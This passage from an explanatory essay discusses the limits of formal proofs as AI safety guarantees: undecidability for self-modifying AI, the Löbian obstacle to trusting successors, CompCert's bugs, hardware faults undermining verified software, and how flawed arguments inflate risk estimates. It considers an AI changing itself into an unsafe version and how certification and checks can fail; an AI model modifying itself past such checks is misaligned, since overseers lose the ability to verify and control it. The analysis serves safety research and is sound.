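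They also pointed out that an AI that always stops is not necessarily safe. Stopping only makes it possible, in principle, to find out whether the AI is safe. The hardest part in practice is writing the judge, which brings back the problem of defining harm.

### Proofs about successors

An AI that rewrites itself is harder to verify because a proof about one version may not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answered Melo and colleagues on this point. He accepted that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But he proved that for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every starting system whether its safety will carry over to the next version. He concluded that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be permanently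 certified as safe.

The theorem assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. It does not cover an AI that changes itself only when it has a valid proof that the new version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code as a sacrifice, and such an AI would have to reject some good changes because it could not prove them safe. How much ability it would lose is an open question. He also wrote that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

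A different obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose an AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To trust the successor in general, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a consistent set of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that the axioms already prove. The AI could give its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the last. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle to trust between an AI and its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to AIs that reason with probabilities, and sketches some basic positive results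 for AIs that maximise expected utility. This kind of trust is weaker than proof, because each generation can add a small chance of error.

### Where the bugs were in a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program's code into instructions for a chip. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built one called CompCert, with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other compilers on large numbers of randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

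CompCert had bugs too, but the team found mistranslations only outside the part that the proof covered. Some came from an early stage that nobody had verified. In other cases, CompCert produced instructions containing numbers too large for the chip, because its mathematical description of the chip left out a size limit. The next tool caught that error. In the verified middle stages, where the other compilers had many bugs, tests using about six years of processor time found no mistranslations.

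This is good evidence that a proof can greatly reduce failures in the part of a system it covers. The missing size limit was a mistake in the world model, and a proof cannot reveal that its own assumptions are wrong. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that some of his code might contain bugs because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have also hacked verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row can change bits in the row next to it, while a proof about the software may depend on memory staying as the program left it. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to chips and sensors. That would remove many false assumptions, but the proofs would then depend on a description of the physical world. Yampolskiy quotes the AI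 researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

### One in a billion or one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how the chance of a flawed argument affects an estimate of risk. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

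P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* given *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is right. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying the last two chances gives one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the report instead claimed to prove that catastrophe was impossible, with the same chance of being wrong, the risk would still be one in a million.

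A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety study for a particle collider in New York State, which put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The study had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but experts had missed the flaw in a study of whether the collider could destroy the Earth.

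Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave out something important, or the calculations may be wrong. Computer-checked proofs help mainly with the third. If each kind of error has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Eliminating calculation errors would reduce that only to about 2 in 1,000.

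A second argument can help more if it is independent of the first. Two proofs that use the same specification are not independent, because an error in the specification would undermine both.

A proof cannot reduce the chance of harm to zero, but that does not mean failure is certain. Any flaw in the proof is there from the start, so the chance that one exists does not grow each year. The initial doubt is therefore an upper limit on the chance that the system ever fails, as it was for the expert who was 90 percent sure that a system had no dangerous flaw. But doubt does accumulate if the proof's assumptions can stop being true, as they would if the tank's gauge wore out.

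In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that an impossibility proof would have to rule out an AI that keeps its goals stable through many rounds of self-modification with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". The undecidability theorems do not rule this out. Yampolskiy rejects partial safety and would not accept even a low probability of failure, but how much risk to accept is a judgement that computability theory cannot settle.

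### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the main reason engineers seldom proved their software correct was the work it took. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, had taken "gargantuan effort". Its developers spent about 20 person-years building the proof and its tools to verify fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the two really hard steps were writing verifiable code and proving it correct, and they hoped AI would take over both. They noted that AI systems proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in one collection in 2020 and 82.6 percent in 2022.

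By late 2026 AI models were settling problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and proof checkers had confirmed some of the results. Software proofs are often long and tedious rather than deep, so this ability should make them much cheaper to produce. Dalrymple and colleagues expected that once good specifications and verification methods existed, checking each new AI system would cost much less. Developers could then require a new proof with every update. That would help with one lasting source of risk, the new faults introduced with each replacement, because the same specification could apply to every version.

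Proofs that take less work are most useful where people can already say exactly what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off-switch. Each would block one route to disaster, even if nobody ever proves that a whole AI is safe.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make harm easier to define. AI can help with the definition too, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications disagree, but people still have to decide which one is right and notice what both leave out. The owner of the payments assistant might soon be able to get a proof, within an afternoon, that it will never pay anyone who is not on the list of approved suppliers. If a fraudster is on the list, the assistant can still pay them without violating the proven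 guarantee.
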